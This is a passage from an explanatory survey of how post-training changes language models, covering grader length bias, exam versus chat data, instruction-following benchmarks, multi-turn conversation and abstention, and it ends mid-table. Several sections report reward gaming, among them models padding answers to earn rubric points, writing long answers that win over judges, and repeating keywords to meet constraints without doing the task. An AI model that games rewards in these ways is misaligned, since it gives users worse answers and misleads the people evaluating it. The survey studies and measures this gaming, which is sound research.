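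Graders that award points for content encourage longer answers more directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training with rubrics, which are checklists of what an answer should contain or avoid. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but they did no better or worse on items that required something to be absent. This is a correlation, but the scoring method could explain it. If a rubric gives a point for each relevant warning, a model can earn more points by listing every warning it can produce, though each added claim could be wrong.

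Training with a model grader can also make answers much longer or much shorter. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 during training, and the results don't show how much of the growth was useful detail. In another run, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one token, and the model finished with a lower score than it started with.

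### Two early comparisons of exam data and chat data

Two older experiments compared training on academic tasks with training on the kinds of requests users make. The first appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They tuned a third copy on about 13,000 prompts, most written by hired labelers and the rest by users, with answers written by the labelers. They then trained this copy further on human preferences to produce InstructGPT. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time (±4 points each).

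InstructGPT had an extra stage of training, so those rates don't isolate the effect of the data. The copy trained only on the labelers' answers is a fairer comparison because it learned by imitation, as the FLAN and T0 models did. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to this copy only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%, even though the copy was trained on 13,000 examples and the other two on a million academic ones.

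Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what people used the model for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The labelers' data may also have had an advantage because some of its prompts came from the same source as the test requests, though from different customers. The academic data still helped, since the FLAN and T0 models did better than untuned GPT-3. The labelers judged overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap was due to style.

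*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the first Tülu models, compared more kinds of data by training copies of LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. For the chat score, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with answers from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows selected results.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding (pass@10) | Chat win rate |
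|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | not tested |
| SuperNI (academic tasks) | 49.7 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan V2 (academic tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| CoT (step-by-step solutions) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (answers by GPT-4) | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT (users' chats with ChatGPT) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of human-written data | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
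| Mixture of human and GPT data | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Training on Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score but the worst chat score. Training on ShareGPT produced the best chat score and came within 1.3 points of Flan V2 on MMLU, so a developer could have built a better chatbot with little loss of knowledge. The tradeoff was larger for math. On GSM8K, the ShareGPT model scored 13 points below the one trained on step-by-step data. Training on the larger mixture closed that gap, but the resulting model's chat win rate was 14 points below the ShareGPT model's.

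The chat scores may partly reflect the preferences of the judge, GPT-4. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. ShareGPT's long, varied answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may have favored them for their length. Human ratings give some reason to doubt GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), but people who judged each answer by itself found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

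### Comparing answers before and after tuning

A developer can measure how tuning changed a particular assistant by giving the same real requests to the model before and after. A few hundred requests are enough to start with, sampled from users who have agreed to this and sorted by type, such as factual questions, explanations, letters, code and vague messages like "it doesn't work". The developer should choose them before tuning and keep them out of the training data. The earlier model should be the last checkpoint before the exam-focused stage, not the base model. Both models should run with the same system prompt, effort setting and token limit.

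This comparison shows what changed, but it doesn't establish that the exam data was the cause, since any further training might have had the same effect. Training a third copy on ordinary conversations for the same number of steps would help separate the effect of the exam data from the effect of further training in general.

The developer should report median length for each type of request, because an overall average can hide opposite changes. Suppose factual answers grow from 10 words to 90 while letters shrink from 250 words to 170. With equal numbers of each, the average is 130 words both before and after, although both kinds of answer have probably become worse. The developer should also report separate counts for hidden reasoning tokens and for answers that hit the token limit.

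A program can then count the share of replies with exam habits in them. Several of these habits have turned up in tuned models:

- One-word replies to requests for an explanation, as in InstructBLIP.
- Words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in ordinary writing, which Huan and colleagues found when a math-trained model wrote a resignation email.
- References to a "grader" that doesn't exist, which LatchBio found in Kimi K3.
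- Repeated announcements of the answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models would solve a competition problem and then endlessly repeat lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They did this more on easy problems, because they reached the answer more often.

Boxed answers should also be counted, because training can reward models for using them. For some of its hard puzzles, OptimalThinkingBench grades only the last boxed answer, and training with a grader like that would reward putting answers in boxes. A person should read a sample of the flagged replies, since a flagged word may be appropriate in context, such as when a character in a story says "Wait".

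The last method is blind paired judgment, in which a judge sees a request with both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It also helps to ask the judge whether each answer would be acceptable by itself, because the better of two bad answers still wins its pair. If the user asked for a particular length or format, the judge should treat a failure to follow it as an error, not a matter of style.

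### Adjusting for the judge's taste in length

Suppose a judge compares answers to 200 requests and declares no ties. The numbers are again made up.

| | Pairs | Tuned model preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's answer is longer | 160 | 104 | 65% |
| Tuned model's answer is shorter | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All pairs | 200 | 118 | 59% |

The tuned model appears to have improved only because it wrote longer answers. It won 59% of the pairs, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 66%. The judge picked the longer answer 65% of the time regardless of which model wrote it, and the tuned model wrote the longer answer in four pairs out of five.

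To adjust for this, an evaluator can fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d,

where *p* is the chance that the judge prefers the tuned model, and *d* is 1 if its answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The judge's taste for length is *b*, and *a* is the advantage that remains when length is equal. Here *a* is 0 and *b* is about 0.62, so the adjusted win rate, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), is 50%. Its interval is wider, about 41% to 59%, because only 40 pairs show what happens when the tuned model writes less. In practice, evaluators use the actual difference in length and may add terms for headings and lists.

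*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting for answer length made AlpacaEval, the GPT-4-judged chat test used in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, agree better with human votes. Its correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The paper also cites a more worrying experiment, in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that training on human preferences had brought over supervised fine-tuning.

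Length doesn't explain every gain, though. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models trained with checkable rewards to models trained with a learned reward model. With the reward model, answers were 400 tokens long when the training prompts were math problems and 729 when they were chat requests. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but didn't change the ranking of the models.

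Not all judges prefer long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at two or three times the length with the same answer, then measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but only 49.5% when it was concise. A newer one from the Allen Institute for AI chose correctly 56.2% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. An evaluator can check a judge the same way before relying on it, by padding some good answers and seeing whether the verdict changes.

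A judge that guided the training is a poor choice for the final comparison. When phi-4's developers added preference tuning guided by a model's judgments, the model's score on Arena-Hard, which uses a GPT-4 judge, rose from 66.5 to 75.4, while its MMLU and MATH scores barely changed. The answers may have improved in ways those exams don't measure, or the model may have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. Ratings from people who played no part in the training could help distinguish between these explanations.

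The adjustment can also remove a real improvement. If the tuned model's letter to the landlord is longer because it cites the right law and sets a deadline, the extra text helps make it better, but the formula can't distinguish that text from padding. An evaluator should report both the raw and adjusted win rates for each type of request. Where they conflict, someone has to read the pairs of answers and decide whether the extra text was useful.

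## Measuring how well the assistant follows instructions

If a tenant asks for a letter of at most 150 words, a 170-word letter is wrong, however well it reads. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't enforce such limits. If a user wants a math problem solved in French in under 100 words, but long English derivations reach the right number slightly more often, training will favor the English derivations. A KL penalty slows this drift, but it doesn't specifically preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

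### Math problems with added instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem with a benchmark called MathIF. It has 420 math problems, from grade-school word problems to competition questions. Each comes with one, two or three constraints that a program can check, drawn from a set of 15 that covers length, language and wording, format, and how the response begins or ends.

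Fu and colleagues score each response in two ways. Soft accuracy is the share of the constraints it meets. Hard accuracy is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With *I* equal to 1 for a constraint the response meets and 0 for one it breaks,

soft = (I₁ + … + Iₙ) / n and hard = I₁ × … × Iₙ.

A version of the cafeteria problem could add three instructions: use at most 50 words, use no commas, and finish with the phrase "Any other questions?" A model replies, "The cafeteria has 3 apples left after lunch. It buys 6 more and ends with 9." The reply follows the first two instructions but omits the closing phrase, so its soft accuracy is 2/3 (0.67) and its hard accuracy is 0. A reward based only on the final answer would still give it full marks.

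The researchers tested 23 open reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a hard accuracy of 50.7% and a soft accuracy of 67.1%. The worst, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, had a hard accuracy of 7.6%. Most models also solved fewer math problems when given constraints. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without constraints and 64.3% with them, so users who ask for a particular format may get wrong answers more often.

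### Comparing finished models and training new ones

In Fu and colleagues' ranking of 23 finished models, those that were better at math usually also followed instructions better. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.77 between hard accuracy and the share of problems solved without constraints. The ranking therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning ability and instruction following trade off against each other. The Qwen3 models came first in all three size groups, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 44.1%, against 41.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning. Qwen's developers had given these models general post-training as well as reasoning training, while several of the weakest models were specialized for math. General post-training may prevent or repair the damage to instruction following, but the models differ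 in too many other ways for the ranking to show this.

A developer can learn more by comparing a reasoning model with the assistant it started from. Fu and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFEval, the older test of checkable instructions. The score fell from 90.4 to 78.7 for DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and by 22.9 points each for s1-32B and OlympicCoder-32B. All three models had learned by imitating long reasoning, which also lowered IFEval scores in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

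The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 base models on math. For SFT, they used about 18,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and in one version they added a small reward for marking the reasoning off from the answer. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
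|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Without the format reward, hard accuracy fell in all twelve cases, while math scores rose in all but one. But a 2-point drop on this benchmark is only about 8 problems and could easily be chance. Only the losses for Qwen2.5-7B are clearly larger. These base models also followed few instructions to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much a good assistant would lose. The three IFEval pairs are better evidence of that, though only for imitation.

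### The effect of longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning reduces compliance by putting too much text between the instruction and the answer. In the three models they examined, compliance was lower where the reasoning was longer, but this could be because harder problems also take more reasoning. A more convincing test used one small model and the same set of grade-school problems. Each time the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight.

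They also trained that model by RL with different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, its final hard accuracy was 19.1% and its math average was 28.7. With a limit of 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8. The difference in hard accuracy is 20 problems, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, which fits the idea that the model loses track of the instruction. But the share of problems the model solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

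### When instruction following becomes an exam

IFEval uses only 25 types of constraint, and developers often train on the same list, as the Tülu 3 team did. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models can follow other constraints. It attaches 58 new types of constraint to real users' requests. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench.

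Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to IFEval's list of constraints. Some of it must come from difficulty, though, since they deliberately chose challenging constraints. One of their experiments gives more direct evidence of narrow learning. They trained models on IFEval's own constraints but changed the numbers, for instance using maximum sentence counts of 20 to 40 when the test uses maximums of 1 to 20. These models did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range, so part of the skill was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

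To address this, they used RLVR to train on more varied constraints. They wrote 29 new constraint types for training, separate from those in IFBench, added IFEval's 25, and combined several constraints in one request. They started from the Tülu 3 checkpoint that had gone through preference tuning but not RLVR.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
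| With training on varied constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| With a preference reward added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

Training on varied constraints greatly improved the model's performance on unfamiliar ones, but its chat score fell by more than a third. In one example, the model had to solve a word problem about a flower shop while using certain keywords and writing at least 972 words, but it repeated the keywords instead of solving the problem. The reward depended on meeting the constraints and not on doing the task, which is the reverse of the weakness in math training.

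Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned reward model. A response that met constraints earned an extra point if the reward model scored it highly, and lost half a point if not. This restored most of the chat score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to about 4.5. A developer who trains for instruction following should therefore reserve some types of constraint for testing only, and separately check whether the responses do what the user wanted.

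### Requests that unfold over several turns

MathIF and most IFEval-style tests give the model all its instructions at once, but users often start with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting benchmark questions into pieces. In one question, Jay is making snowballs. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before he has enough, then reveals in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will say 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because 8 melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

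The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. When the models got a question in pieces over several messages, their scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they got the whole question at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

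Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. The 90th-percentile score, which shows what a model can do on a good run, fell by 16%, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but less reliably. They tended to propose a full solution too early and then keep relying on it after new details had made it wrong.

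This study doesn't isolate exam tuning as the cause, because Laban and colleagues tested finished models and had no copies from before the tuning. Exam-style benchmarks supply the whole question and reward an immediate answer, so they could encourage the habit, but so could other single-message training data. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability. Further training can close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's score on split-up questions rose from 44.7% to 71.7% after training that used its own single-message behavior as a guide to good answers.

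A developer can test for an effect of tuning by giving the earlier and the tuned checkpoint the same questions, both whole and split across a conversation. Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 80% on whole questions and 60% on split ones, while the tuned one scores 90% and 60%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 30 because the gain on whole questions didn't carry over to split ones, but the tuned model is no worse in conversation. If it scored 50% on the split questions, the tuning would have done harm.

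### Multi-turn results for newer models

Newer models still have this problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests in early 2026 and found the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classified the difficulty with multi-turn instructions as weakened but still present.

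Conversations in which users change their minds are a harder test. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models with simulated users who reveal details, revise them and switch tasks. GPT-5.5's score on GSM8K problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, which was no better than the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. On 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, a difference of one.

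A user's suggestion can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the user then rejects it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks. In one task, a user buying 4 bags considers buying 2 instead and then decides against it, so the right total is still the price of 4. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the task in one message, 55.4% over several turns, and 47.4% when the user also proposed and rejected a change. When tasks were spread over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3 points on code but fell from 94.4% to 43.0% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on those split-up database tasks, even though some were much weaker than others. This suggests that something in the test itself may be holding scores down.

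### Instructions about the reasoning

Users and developers may also want to control how a model reasons, for instance by having it check its assumptions before answering or reason in a language they can read. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to follow six kinds of instruction about its reasoning, such as using only capital letters or staying within a word limit. Before training, the model complied 13% of the time.

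In this method, the model starts a response, and an editor (a program or another model) finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction. The editor replaces as little text as possible, fewer than two tokens on average, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the response complies, and the model is then trained toward the corrected tokens only. The offline version makes all the edits before training, while the online version keeps making new edits as the model improves. The table compares both versions with other methods. The math test has 400 olympiad-level problems and no instructions about reasoning.

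| Training | Obeys the six trained kinds | Obeys three new kinds | Olympiad math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the full edited responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for obeying | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Online editing raised compliance by 84 points and lowered math scores by about 2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Imitating GPT-5 lowered math scores by 18 points. So a model can become more compliant without losing much math ability, although these scores don't measure how well it solves problems while following an instruction.

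The online version lost its lead on new kinds of instruction, complying 34% of the time, half as often as the offline version. Yakovleva and colleagues saw a similar limit when they taught the model to draft an answer, check it against the user's constraint and revise it. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for the types of constraint used in training but fell from 93% to 91% for other types. The model usually failed at the checking step, catching and revising only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint.

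## Measuring overconfidence and willingness to say "I don't know"

An assistant can follow every instruction in a request it shouldn't have answered. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good assistant asks for the weight. This is a form of abstention, declining to give a definite answer because the model doesn't know it or the question doesn't have one. A related quality is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers and states 70% confidence in each, about 70 of them are right.

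### Why exam grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently because training and evaluation reward it. Their argument starts with pre-training, in which a base model learns to write text like its training data. That data includes many statements of people's birthdays, so the model learns to write such statements too, even about people whose birthdays it never properly learned. It can't work out the birthdays of people who aren't famous from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a base model's error rate on patternless facts like these is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training data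 contain no errors.

Post-training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but, the argument goes, exam grading discourages that answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. So if two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher on average than one that abstains when unsure.

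Kalai and colleagues then checked the grading of ten influential benchmarks, eight from two leaderboards and two well-known standalone tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, an unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6. The count slightly overstates the problem, because "I don't know" is rarely a sensible answer to some IFEval prompts, such as a request for a summary without commas.

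The last step of the argument is that models learn to guess because developers tune them to do well on these benchmarks. This step is the least secure. The proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximize its score, but not that training makes real models behave this way. Showing that would require experiments, which Kalai and colleagues didn't run.

### How a penalty changes the best strategy

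Suppose a model takes a test with 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Strategy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty, guessing scores 10 points more than abstaining. With one point off for each error, it scores 20 points less. With a penalty of a third of a point, both strategies would score 60, because the 30 wrong guesses would cancel the 10 points gained from the 10 correct ones.

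In general, if a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, the right penalty is t/(1 − t). An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match their formula.)

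One proposal is to add penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering. If this threshold is secret, a model that answers more often will score best under a low penalty and one that abstains more often will score best under a high penalty, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of penalty. If the threshold is in the prompt, a single model could adjust when it answers and score best at every threshold.

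Telling models that wrong answers will be penalized hasn't been enough to make them cautious. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school math, medical and science questions. They told the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain for 0. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 25, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains loses an average of 1.6 points per question, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

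Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none, but their experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the penalty for wrong answers from one that is overconfident. At a penalty of 25, a model should answer if it is more than 96% sure, so one that is wrongly 99% sure should still answer. A user would get the same wrong answers from either kind of model.

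### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

In *TruthRL*, the most direct test of the guessing argument, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two assistants on factual questions, each with a different reward. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first gave −1 for "I don't know" and the second gave 0. The table shows average percentages over four benchmarks, which the assistants answered without documents to consult.

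| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Right or wrong | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Right or wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. Qwen's abstentions fell by about 15 points, while its correct answers rose by 6 points and its wrong answers by 9. On an exam that counts only correct answers, the score would show the 6-point gain but not the increase in wrong answers.

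Wrong answers don't always increase when a model abstains less, because the model can also get better at finding correct answers. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the same reward again almost eliminated abstention, but Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 52.2%. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 46.5% to 50.1%.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss after training on math. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a right-or-wrong reward and an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained math problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third, SelfAware, contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

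After training, the models refused at most 2% of the questions in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and 8%, 9% and 16% in the other three. But they rarely refused before training either, averaging somewhere between 0% and 20%, so training mostly removed a tendency that was already weak. One of the clearer declines was on UMWP, a set of math word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30% of the questions to refusing 8%.

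AbstentionBench covers more kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, grouped into six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

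The datasets also contain answerable questions, to detect models that abstain too often. Llama 3.1 8B classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, with the assistants they started from. Abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on math and science questions, the subjects that such training emphasizes. But the average covers only two models. Both learned by imitating long solutions, so the result can't show how training with a right-or-wrong reward affects abstention.

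In a separate, more relevant test of the Tülu 3 checkpoints, SFT and preference tuning improved abstention in most of the six situations, and then RLVR reduced it. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on them had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions.

### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

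More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning than in the final answer, so some of it never reached the user.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models at many points while they worked on unanswerable math problems. At each point, the researchers asked for an immediate answer and an explanation of why the problem had no solution. Some of the models' original attempts had gone around in circles until they reached the token limit. In over half of these cases, the model said "I don't know" at one or more interruptions. Repeated interruptions gave each model many chances to say this by luck, but the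 models also often explained correctly what was wrong with the problem.

Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Most of the classifiers were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. They used this signal to encourage the models to abstain at the right moment, which raised the abstention rate of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 16.9% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point.

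These models could often recognize an unanswerable question but didn't act on it, so a developer may be able to restore abstention without teaching them much that is new. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a system prompt that described when to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues got less encouraging results by stating penalties, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can notice that a question lacks the dog's weight by reading it carefully, but to decide whether to risk a 25-point penalty, it has to estimate its own chance of being wrong.

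### Adding unanswerable questions to the training data

Shi and colleagues tried to restore refusal by making 10% of the math problems unanswerable. They had OpenAI's o3-mini remove a necessary detail or make it vague, then rewarded the model being trained for replying "I don't know" to those problems. The table compares percentages after ordinary training and after training with the altered problems.

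| Model | Refusal, unanswerable math (UMWP) | Refusal, unanswerable factual (SelfAware) | Accuracy, competition math (AMC23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable math problems, but their AMC23 scores fell by 3 to 8 points. The smallest model's score fell by 10 points and it barely learned to refuse, although it did learn to refuse when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so these measurements are imprecise even though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the Qwen models' scores did not fall and Llama's fell by 3 points.

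The high refusal rates on SelfAware are hard to interpret because nobody checked whether the same models also refused factual questions they could have answered. All five answerable test sets were math. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may be good at recognizing them, or it may refuse almost anything that doesn't look like a math problem. The training data could also have encouraged unnecessary refusals, because in a manual check about 13% of the problems altered by o3-mini weren't properly unanswerable.

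Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, designed a reward to prevent this. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and the model gets the other 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing or wrong. A reply that identifies the missing weight also helps the dog owner more than a bare refusal.

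This discourages refusing every question. About 70% of the questions in the training mix were answerable, so refusing every question without explanation would earn an average of 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.61 points, compared with 0 for answering every question wrongly. (A correctly formatted reply earns a further point in either case, so the difference stays the same.) Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model got better at abstaining and explaining while still doing well on answerable questions. They also measured how often it wrongly said "I don't know" to an answerable question, which Shi and colleagues did not measure for factual questions.

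### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so low confidence was often justified.

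Calibration was measured by expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so a score of 0 means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tasks | ECE on six other tasks |
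|---|---|---|---|---|
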